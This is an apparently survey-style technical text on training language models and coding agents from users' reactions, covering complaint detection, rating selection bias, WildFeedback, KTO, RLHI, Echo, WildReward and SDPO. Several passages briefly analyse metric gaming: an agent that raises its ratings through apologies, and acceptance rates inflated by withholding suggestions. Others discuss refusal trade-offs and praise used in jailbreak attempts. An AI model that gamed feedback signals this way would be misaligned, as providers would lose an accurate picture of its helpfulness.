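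Complaints are much more common, at least among programmers. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 logged sessions between coding agents and developers working on public projects. In the sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Yet a model that rated each session's success from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of all sessions at least 50. Corrections are therefore often steps towards a result the developer accepts, and a provider that counted each one as a failure would penalize many sessions that went well. Positive feedback is rare. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found it in 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just leave.

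It isn't always obvious whether a message is a complaint. "Now add a test for the login page" could be the next step in a plan or a reproach for having left the test out. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) has a model decide such cases by a written rule. A user pushes back if she corrects the agent, stops it mid-turn or changes direction because of what it did. She doesn't push back if she gives the next step after the agent has finished what she asked for, or supplies information that the agent couldn't have had. A question that casts doubt on one of the agent's choices counts as a correction, but a plain request for an explanation doesn't. The model must consider what the agent had just done and not rely on tone alone.

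Edits are stronger evidence, because the developer has to work with the resulting code. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues logged, 59.4% of agent-written code survived into the developers' commits (saved versions of the project), and developers deleted about 30% of it. Survival was higher, at 65.0%, in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues warn that this could reflect either better work or less scrutiny. Their security scans give some support to the second explanation, since commits from these sessions introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where human and agent had shared the writing.

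Even a clearly labeled button can produce misleading feedback. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where an AI system comments on research papers, and users can vote on each comment or mark it as resolved. Users resolved 41% of the comments they had voted down and only 24% of those they had voted up, so many of them probably clicked "resolved" to get rid of a bad comment. The paper instead treats these clicks as a sign that users act on the comments.

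A further question from the user can be a good or a bad sign. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) point out that follow-up questions may show that an answer made the user curious, while repeated rephrasing of one question suggests that the answers aren't helping. Silence is the most ambiguous sign, because a developer who closes the editor may have finished or given up. Abandoned sessions may also never enter the log. The average success rating of Baumann and colleagues' sessions was 73.2, but they calculate that it would be 51.2 if abandoned sessions with a rating of zero made up 30% of the true total.

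### Who bothers to rate

Suppose a coding agent completes 1,000 sessions and pleases the user in 900 of them. If 1% of pleased users and 10% of displeased users leave a rating, the provider receives 9 positive ratings and 10 negative ones. Only 9 of the 19 ratings (47%) are positive, although 90% of users were pleased. More data wouldn't correct this bias, because a million sessions would yield 9,000 positive and 10,000 negative ratings.

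In general, if a share $p$ of users are pleased, and pleased and displeased users leave ratings at rates $a$ and $b$, then

$$\frac{\text{positive ratings}}{\text{negative ratings}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

In the example, the true odds of 9 to 1 shrink by a factor of ten, to 0.9 to 1.

A provider can still use such ratings to compare two versions of the agent, as long as $a/b$ is the same for both. A version that pleased 95% of users would get 66% positive ratings and would correctly rank above the old version. But the agent's behaviour can affect which users leave ratings. A new version might please only 85% of users but apologise so well for its mistakes that displeased users are just five times as likely to rate as pleased ones. Its ratings would be 53% positive, so a provider that relied on them would prefer it to the version that pleased 90%.

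A provider also cannot assume that unhappy users are the ones who give feedback. On the paper-review website, users voted on about 2.5% of comments, and upvotes outnumbered downvotes by 1.44 to 1. These votes are consistent with very different levels of satisfaction. The share of comments that pleased their readers would be 93% if displeased users were ten times as likely to vote as pleased users, but 42% if pleased users were twice as likely to vote.

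Rating habits also vary by subject. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% in deployed products, with users rating some kinds of conversation 10 to 30 times as often as others. An agent that learns from ratings would therefore learn mostly from the kinds of task that users often rate. The paper proposes a correction for this bias but tests it only on simulated ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude, cautions against comparing rates in rated conversations with rates in general traffic, since users may rate mainly the best and worst answers. It still treats trends over time as informative, which is reasonable if the people who rate, and their reasons for rating, stay roughly the same.

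### Learning to recognise satisfaction

A provider with few ratings and many conversations can use the rated ones to learn how people express satisfaction, then look for the same expressions elsewhere. Lin and colleagues do this with a method called SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), which has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a rated conversation together with its thumbs-up or thumbs-down and names up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
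2. GPT-4 condenses these observations into a short rubric. They are too many for one prompt, so it works through them in batches and carries the rubric from each batch into the next.
3. GPT-4 applies the finished rubric to conversations that nobody rated.

The method assumes that the rubric retains what matters in a conversation. If $C$ is the conversation, $y$ the user's verdict, and $\mathcal{S}(C)$ and $\mathcal{D}(C)$ the signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in it, then

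$$P(y \mid C) \approx P\big(y \mid \mathcal{S}(C), \mathcal{D}(C)\big)$$

Rubrics have an advantage over an ordinary reward model because people can read them. A low score comes with a reason, such as the user having corrected a fact, and different products get different rubrics. But the criteria come from the minority of users who give ratings, and they may express themselves differently from other users. GPT-4 is also given the rating when it looks for reasons, so it may attribute the rating to something in the text when the user clicked for another reason.

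### WildFeedback, step by step

In *WildFeedback*, Shi and colleagues adapted SPUR's criteria to produce training data from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that includes 148,715 with more than one turn. All the paper's evidence therefore comes from chat logs, not from agents at work or from live deployment.

GPT-4 first checked every user message against nine criteria for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction. The satisfaction criteria were gratitude, learning, compliance with the model's advice, praise, sharing personal details, humour, acknowledgment, a positive closing, and "getting there" (the answers are improving but aren't yet right). The dissatisfaction criteria were negative feedback, a request for revision, pointing out a factual error, unrealistic expectations, not engaging with the model's questions, feeling ignored, perceiving lower quality than before,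 insufficient detail, and a mismatch of style. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. Shi and colleagues report that about 12.8% of conversations contained such signals. That share matches the sum of the two counts, so they seem to have counted conversations with both kinds of signal twice.

To check GPT-4's labels, four expert annotators labeled 50 conversations. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) between GPT-4 and the annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, and the annotators' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.70 and 0.54. Of the complaints GPT-4 flagged, 83.3% were genuine, but it found only 48.4% of the genuine ones. The sample also had an unusually high share of complaints. The reported figures imply that GPT-4 flagged about 17% of the sample's messages as dissatisfied, compared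 with 4.4% in the whole dataset. False alarms usually make up a larger share of the flags where real complaints are rarer, so the 83.3% may be too high for the dataset as a whole.

People find far more feedback in the same source if they define it broadly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) counted any rephrasing of the request and any demand for missing information as feedback. They labeled a small sample of 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in their hand-labeled conversations. A figure such as 12.8% therefore depends heavily on how feedback is defined and detected.

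Next, GPT-4 read the user's reaction and summarized what she wanted. If a developer had written "I only asked you to fix the date parser, why is the login page different?", the summary might be that the user wants changes confined to the fault she reported. Shi and colleagues used this summary to build a preference pair. The prompt was the conversation before the answer that drew the complaint, and the rejected answer was the one ChatGPT had given. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer, with the summary as its instructions and a reminder that the response should be safe. This produced 20,281 pairs.

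In a second version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. GPT-4 compared them, using the user's preferences as a checklist, and Shi and colleagues dropped the pairs in which the supposedly better answer didn't win. This left 9,194 to 11,509 pairs, depending on the model. They kept all the pairs GPT-4 had written, although somewhat fewer than 30% of a sample of 500 had failed the same check.

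The data are therefore only partly the users' own. A real person asked the question and complained about the answer, but she never saw the "preferred" answer, and a model guessed what would have satisfied her. (A newer technique, self-distillation, learns from the same kind of conversation without a separately written answer.)

Shi and colleagues then trained three small models by imitation of the preferred answers, followed by direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained copies on UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of prompts for which GPT-4 chooses the better of several answers. They regenerated UltraFeedback's answers so that the same models wrote the answers in both datasets. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, the models beat a fixed reference model in the following percentages of cases, according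 to a GPT-4 judge:

| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback, GPT-4's answers | WildFeedback, GPT-4's answers | UltraFeedback, own answers | WildFeedback, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 15.4 | 30.5 | 32.4 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| LLaMA 3 | 20.6 | 32.6 | 32.9 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 2 | 24.9 | 27.6 | 27.9 | 29.2 | 36.1 |

WildFeedback did better than UltraFeedback in every pairing here, though the difference between them was usually much smaller than the improvement either made over the untrained model. Shi and colleagues describe WildFeedback's advantage as consistent, but it did better in 19 of 24 comparisons across all their benchmark measures. For example, when GPT-4 had written the answers, Qwen 2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback on two of the four measures.

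WildFeedback also tested the models on 540 held-out prompts from conversations in which users had complained. GPT-4 preferred the LLaMA 3 model trained on WildFeedback data in 45.5% of cases and the one trained on UltraFeedback in 38.8%. When GPT-4 also saw the user's preferences, the WildFeedback model's share of wins rose to 50.8%. But GPT-4 had detected the complaints, summarized them and written the preferred answers, so it was judging how well a model had learned GPT-4's interpretation of the users.

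The comparison has another weakness. WildFeedback's prompts are whole conversations that average 929 tokens, while UltraFeedback's prompts average 159. Models trained on WildFeedback may have done better because its prompts are longer and more realistic, whether or not the complaints helped.

### Is the feedback noise?

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the value of the prompts from the value of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write three sets of about 20,000 answers. One set answered prompts from randomly chosen conversations. Another answered only prompts where the user had been unhappy with the original answer, but GPT-4o-mini didn't see the complaint. For the last set it did see the complaint. Two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, then learned by imitating the answers, and GPT-4 graded them on 80 fairly short questions from MT-Bench and 500 longer, more complex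 requests from WildBench. With prompts from WildChat, the scores were:

| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Prompts with complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Prompts with complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

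Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave both models their best MT-Bench scores but their worst WildBench scores after training. On WildBench, Vicuna fell below its untrained score, while Mistral improved a lot, but less than it did from answers to random prompts. With prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats from a site where people compare chatbots, the complaints helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench.

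Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Praise was also unreliable, because many of the users who praised an answer in the LMSYS chats were trying to get the model to break its safety rules. Liu and colleagues also tried simply training Vicuna to give praised answers more often and criticised answers less often. With WildChat data, this barely changed its MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score to 24.3.

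By contrast, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that complaints do help and that the usual automatic judges miss the improvement. So that the right answers would be known, they took a strong model's responses to 500 hard questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, and had another model insert errors. In one example, a database command that deletes inactive users becomes a command that deletes all users. A model then tried to improve each faulty response, once with a simulated user complaint that explained the fix and once without. They repeated the procedure with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs. The table gives the percentage of problems fixed. Its last column covers cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, and shows how often a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged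 that revision the better one.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge picked the fixed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 | 54.6 |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 80.8 | 80.9 |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 | 34 |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26 | 53 | 54 |

Even being told only that something was wrong helped Qwen3-8B, whose rate on planted errors rose from 49.2% to 59.5%. The judge saw only the question and the two responses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without a complaint contained more style changes, which the judge tended to reward. They also found that a model is worse at judging a problem it couldn't have fixed unaided. Their explanation is that complaints carry information the model doesn't have.

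The results for planted errors are convincing because human annotators largely agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a response was fixed (a kappa of 0.81). For real complaints, the kappa was only 0.24. The model judging these fixes also saw the complaint, so "fixed" means roughly that the new response did what the user asked. This measure clearly favors responses written with the complaint in view.

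The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare GPT-4o-mini's answers to LMSYS prompts. The answers written with the user's complaint won only 19% of the time when the reward model didn't see the complaint, and 48% when it did. This fits the blind spot that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe. Shi and colleagues also found that GPT-4 often didn't choose the "preferred" answers until it saw the user's preferences. The two studies also measure different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint helps to fix the answer it was about, while Liu and colleagues trained models and tested them on new questions, where a lesson from one user's complaint may not apply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their finding to hold for training too, but they didn't train any models to test this.

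Part of the difference probably comes from which complaints each group used for training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that reflected only personal taste, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying it should be vegan. Their filter kept 47.9% of the real complaints. Liu and colleagues applied no such filter, so their models may have learned to answer as if every user shared those tastes.

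Biased judging might explain some of the poor WildBench results, since GPT-4 graded them. But GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, where the complaints mostly helped, so the bias would have to be stronger for long and complex requests, which is plausible but untested.

The value of users' complaints also depends on whether the provider has a stronger model to learn from. GPT-4o-mini was better than most of the models that users had complained about and could avoid many of those models' mistakes without seeing the complaints. Gemini 3 Flash fixed most planted errors unaided, whereas Qwen3-8B gained much more from the complaints. A company training its best model has no stronger one to copy, so complaints should be more useful to it than they were in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

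### Consent, retention and private text

A complaint is useful for training only with the conversation around it, which may contain a person's medical history or a company's source code. WildChat obtained consent by offering free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats collected. *SWE-chat* covers developers who installed a logging tool and published its logs with their code, and it includes only projects whose licences allow redistribution. These ways of getting consent also affect who is in the data. WildChat attracted people who wanted free access, and Baumann and colleagues describe the developers in *SWE-chat* as early adopters who may not be typical.

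A developer who agrees may still paste in a colleague's email or a customer's records, and those people have not agreed. Both projects therefore use software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues also search for passwords and access keys, which are a particular danger in coding logs. Such filters look for recognisable patterns, so they can miss a description that identifies someone without naming her. WildChat replaces users' internet addresses with scrambled codes, but Shi and colleagues note that researchers could still use these codes, together with browser details, to infer which conversations came from the same person.

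A rating can also change how long a company keeps a conversation. According to *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic limits the retention of ordinary Claude conversations but keeps rated ones for longer, and the paper's analysis of trends over time depended on this. A user who clicks a thumb may not realize that this also keeps the conversation on record for longer. Short retention limits training, because a provider can't connect a developer's revert to the agent's work if it has already deleted the session. Deleting a conversation after training on it doesn't undo the changes to the model's weights.

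Protecting users' privacy can also make selective rating harder to detect. The operators of the paper-review website chose not to track users beyond their votes, clicks and comments on the reviews, so they can't tell whether 407 upvotes came from hundreds of readers or a few enthusiastic ones.

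## Turning users' reactions into weight updates

Suppose a developer reverts a date-parser fix and complains that it also changed the login page. Standard preference training cannot use this reaction directly, because it compares several answers to the same request and a user normally sees only one. The revert is evidence against this patch, but there is no preferred patch to compare it with. The agent could offer two patches every time, but then the developer would have to review twice as much code for each fix.

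Single reactions are also hard to compare. One developer may revert a decent attempt at a very hard bug while another keeps a sloppy fix for a typo. A model that learned to treat the first patch as bad and the second as good would partly learn how hard the requests were and how strict the users were. When one person compares two patches for the same request, both influences cancel out.

Methods for training on single reactions differ in what they use in place of the missing answer: an average over the model's own outputs, a corrected version of the answer, a reward model's score, or the probabilities the model assigns after reading the complaint. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from logged chats and annotated datasets. Only one, a code-completion system at Tencent, has results from live use.

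### Single labels instead of pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Shi and colleagues used for *WildFeedback*, shows where the need for pairs comes from. Under a divergence penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

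The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another answer to the same prompt. Let $r_\theta(x,y)$ stand for the log ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ of the model in training. DPO puts the difference between two such ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss:

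$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The language model acts as its own reward model, and training makes the preferred answer $y_w$ more likely relative to the rejected answer $y_l$. $Z(x)$ cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, so it stays in the formula if there is only one answer.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace the second answer with a reference point. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The method needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. Its loss is

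$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

with the following terms:

- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the log ratio from DPO, or implied reward. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
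- $z_0$ is the reference point, the average of $r_\theta$ over the model's own answers. This is the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly the logistic function $\sigma$ levels off as an answer moves away from the reference point.
- $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights of desirable and undesirable answers. $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies, and its only purpose is to keep the loss above zero.

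Suppose training has doubled the probability of a certain patch, so $r_\theta = \log 2 \approx 0.69$, and suppose $z_0 = 0.2$ and the other parameters are 1. The loss is 0.38 if the developer kept the patch and 0.62 if she reverted it. If she reverted it, training reduces the patch's probability.

The reference point $z_0$ also discourages the model from raising the probability of a good answer through a crude change that affects all its outputs, because $z_0$ would rise too and the loss would hardly improve. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require generating many new answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the log ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little compute.

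Users' labels are usually unbalanced, and the two weights can compensate for this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ lies between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. In *WildReward* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues found negative feedback in about 17% of 10,000 follow-up messages sampled from WildChat, and positive feedback in about 1%. With $\lambda_U = 1$, the rule would give each positive message a weight of 17 to 25.5. A sarcastic "thanks" misclassified as praise would then count as much as 17 or more complaints.

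KTO limits the damage from wrong labels in another way. Before training, $r_\theta$ is zero for every answer, and all answers with the same label carry equal weight. If the rest of the data then pushes the model strongly against an example's label, that example loses its influence. When the quantity inside $\sigma$ reaches −4, the example's gradient is down to 7% of its maximum. DPO instead gives 98% of the maximum weight to a pair that the model ranks wrongly by the same margin. So if a developer reverted a good patch only because a release was due, her revert might have little effect on training with KTO. But a correct label on an unusual case that the model most needed to learn could lose its influence in the same way.

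Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on annotated data, with GPT-4 as the judge of open-ended answers. They used KTO to train Mistral-7B on one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, a public dataset, which cut the amount of training data by 72%. The model beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full set of pairs. The margins of error overlap, so the result shows that KTO can work without pairs but doesn't show that it is better than DPO. In another test, they randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers, and a KTO-trained Llama-7B still outperformed its DPO counterpart. Random discarding is an easier test than deployment, where the users who give praise may differ from those who don't. They recommend KTO for feedback that comes as single labels, and DPO for pairs with little noise and few contradictions. They also warn that KTO with equal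 weights favours the majority when feedback is contradictory.

### Rewriting the answer that drew the complaint

Reducing the developer's message to a label discards most of what she wrote, including her description of a better patch that leaves the login page unchanged. A model can write that patch, and the two patches form the missing pair. *WildFeedback* built its data this way. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, from researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, extends the idea in a method called RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction), also using WildChat logs.

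GPT-4o first sorts users' messages, and it classed 26.5% of them as new attempts at a request that include some feedback. For each of these, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrites its previous answer using the feedback. A model also summarises each user's past conversations as a "persona", such as a person who likes statistics and short answers. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, then scores both answers given the persona, and the researchers drop any rewrite that scores lower than the original. A further filter removes pairs of low overall quality. Training uses the DPO loss, with the persona added to the prompt for both answers, so the model can learn to apply a preference to a type of user instead of to everyone.

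As a control, the researchers had the model write a new answer without seeing its first attempt or the user's feedback. The table gives win rates on a test built from WildChat users' conversations and scores on two standard benchmarks. In the WildChat test, OpenAI's o3 judged each answer against ChatGPT's original one.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
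|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers, feedback hidden | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

On the WildChat test, 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained did not require the user's feedback. On the standard benchmarks, nearly all of the gain came without it. Liu and colleagues, who hid complaints from GPT-4o-mini, also found that much of the benefit of users' conversations comes from the users' prompts. The feedback adds more on tests of what a particular user would like.

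Training on the rewrites improved the results on WildChat users by about 23 points with the filters, but by only 2.5 points without them. The reward model was trained outside deployment, and its scores determine which users' complaints affect the weights. If it undervalues something users want, the filter will remove the examples that could have taught the language model to provide it.

The complaints may also not match the answers they follow. To avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones written by Llama. The users were complaining about ChatGPT's replies, and Llama's may not have had the same faults.

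Many requests draw no feedback. For these, a second version of RLHI generates 64 answers, has the reward model score them for the user's persona, and trains on the best and worst. Using personas with the same reward model raised the win rate on personalisation from 52.7% to 61.0% but made almost no difference on the standard benchmarks. In one study, ten people preferred the two versions' answers to the untrained model's 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They were judging other people's conversations, so the study doesn't show how satisfied the original users would have been.

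### Learning from the code that users keep

A developer may also fix the agent's work herself. Her correction provides a better answer, so no model has to infer what she wanted. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses such corrections to train the code-completion model in Tencent's CodeBuddy, which suggests code as a developer types. At the time, it had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each triggered an average of 273 requests a day.

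Suppose a developer types `total =`, the model suggests `sum(prices)`, and she changes this to `sum(prices) * (1 + tax)`. Echo turns the episode into a training example as follows:

1. It records the code before and after the cursor at the moment of the request. These two blocks mark the ends of a gap.
2. It watches the gap while she works. When she moves to another file or edits one of the two blocks, it takes whatever now stands between them as her final version.
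3. A larger language model cuts this text down to what would have been a sensible single suggestion, because she may have gone on to write twenty more lines in the same gap.
4. Another check removes faulty code, passwords and cases where the gap's content doesn't fit the context.

The model then learns to produce the final version from the surrounding code. If $c_1, \dots, c_T$ are the tokens of that version, the loss is

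$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid \text{code before}, \text{code after}, c_{<t})$$

This is ordinary imitation, and the suggestion that she changed gets no reward or penalty. Dong and colleagues say their general approach could use reinforcement learning for tasks with many steps, but they didn't need it for single suggestions. Some examples have an empty target, which teaches the model when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty target for every ten others worked best, and a larger share made the model too reluctant to offer code.

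Over five months of use inside Tencent Cloud, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, it rose from 25.01% with the earlier model to 37.55% with Echo. Such evidence from live deployment is rare, but the acceptance rate can rise without the model becoming more helpful. If developers accepted 257 of 1,000 suggestions, the model could raise the rate from 25.7% to 35.7% just by withholding 280 suggestions they would have rejected. Withholding suggestions probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the share of all code that came from the model also rose, though by less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside Tencent Cloud and from 36.05% to 40.58% outside. Dong and colleagues kept revising their data pipeline during the five months and report no control group that stayed on the old model, so other changes may have contributed.

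Echo assumes that the final code is correct because the developer is responsible for it, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this code may be a temporary workaround. Similarly, if a developer accepts a faulty suggestion without reading it, the model's mistake becomes a training target.

### A reward model that learns from reactions

Rewrites and edits produce training data only for requests that a user has already reacted to. A reward model can score any number of answers to new requests, and those scores can be used to form preference pairs. Peng and colleagues trained one such model, WildReward, on WildChat logs without preference pairs.

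They had an open-weights model, gpt-oss-120b, sort users' reactions into explicit rejection, error correction, positive engagement (such as a relevant follow-up question) and explicit satisfaction, and gave these the scores 1 to 4. They left out messages without clear feedback, which were the large majority. This produced about 186,000 examples. The reward model sees the conversation and the answer, but not the reaction, and it estimates three probabilities: that the score is above 1, above 2 and above 3. If $x$ is the conversation with the answer and $y$ is the score, the loss is

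$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k \mid x) + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}(y>k)$ is 1 if the score is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. This technique, ordinal regression, uses the order of the four categories without assuming that they are equally far apart. The reward is the expected score, $1 + \sum_k P(y>k \mid x)$. A patch with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 would get a reward of 2.6.

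A score based on users' reactions partly reflects how hard the request was, since even good answers to hard questions draw complaints. This does little harm in training if the reward model only ranks answers to the same prompt, because the difficulty is the same for each answer.

Users' complaints about refusals had a surprisingly large effect. When a chatbot declines a dangerous request, the user often objects, and the objection looks like evidence of a bad answer. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b find such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. With these corrections, the smaller of their two reward models ranked a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5% without them. Peng and colleagues present this as a clear improvement, but their table also shows that the share of correct choices fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests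 that a cautious model might wrongly refuse.

On tests of reward models, the larger version of WildReward had mixed results against models trained on preference pairs. It led on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge substance despite differences in style, with 69.7% against 62.8% for the next best. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, while the best pair-trained model scored 95.1%. On another benchmark, it trailed several competitors at predicting human preferences, although it was trained on real people's reactions. WildReward is built on Qwen3, which is newer than its competitors' base models, so these comparisons don't isolate the value of users' feedback. A cleaner comparison used datasets of equal size, and the one with ten times as many users produced a consistently better reward model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also found that its method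 worked better with data from 1,268 users than with a similar amount from ten.

Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts that did not come from WildChat. During training, the current model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and DPO used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for training with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference pairs. When the pairs came from answers that the original model had written in advance, the average reached only 58.6. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to those answers becoming outdated as the model changed. Those pairs were also chosen from four answers per prompt instead of eight, which may explain part of the difference.

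### Self-distillation with hindsight

A reward model still reduces each answer to one number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one answer described as redundant but correct and another as compact but full of typos. Both might receive a reward of 0.8, although they need different changes. A single number also doesn't identify which words caused the problem.

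Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message to get a separate signal for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's answer. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), relies on the fact that language models can often correct an answer after a user complains about it. SDPO gives the model the original conversation $x$ and the user's later message $o$, introduced as a future message that should guide the answer. Without asking for a corrected answer, it then measures the probability the model now assigns to each token of its original answer. The model's output distribution given both $x$ and $o$, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o)$, is called the hindsight policy.

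Let $p_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ be the probability of the $i$-th token, $y_i$, given the conversation and the earlier tokens of the answer, $y_{<i}$. Let $q_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})$ be its probability once the model has also seen the later message. The token's advantage is the change in its log probability:

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

If the complaint makes a token less likely, the token has a negative advantage, and training reduces its probability in similar conversations. Training reinforces tokens that the complaint makes more likely.

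In an example from the paper, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability after the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
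| water | 0.70 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the answer should have stopped. The later words have advantages near zero because each probability is conditioned on the earlier tokens, and after "YES, water is" the word "wet" is likely either way. KTO would have labeled the whole answer bad, including the correct "YES".

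The same update also follows from distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output probabilities. Here the hindsight policy is the teacher and the ordinary policy is the student, although both are the same network. The loss is the divergence between them, added up over the positions in the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

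The bar means that training holds the teacher fixed during the update. To see the equivalence, take one position and write $\pi_\theta(v)$ and $\bar\pi(v)$ for the probabilities that student and teacher give to a possible token $v$. The gradient of the divergence is

$$\sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\bar\pi(v)} + \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v)$$

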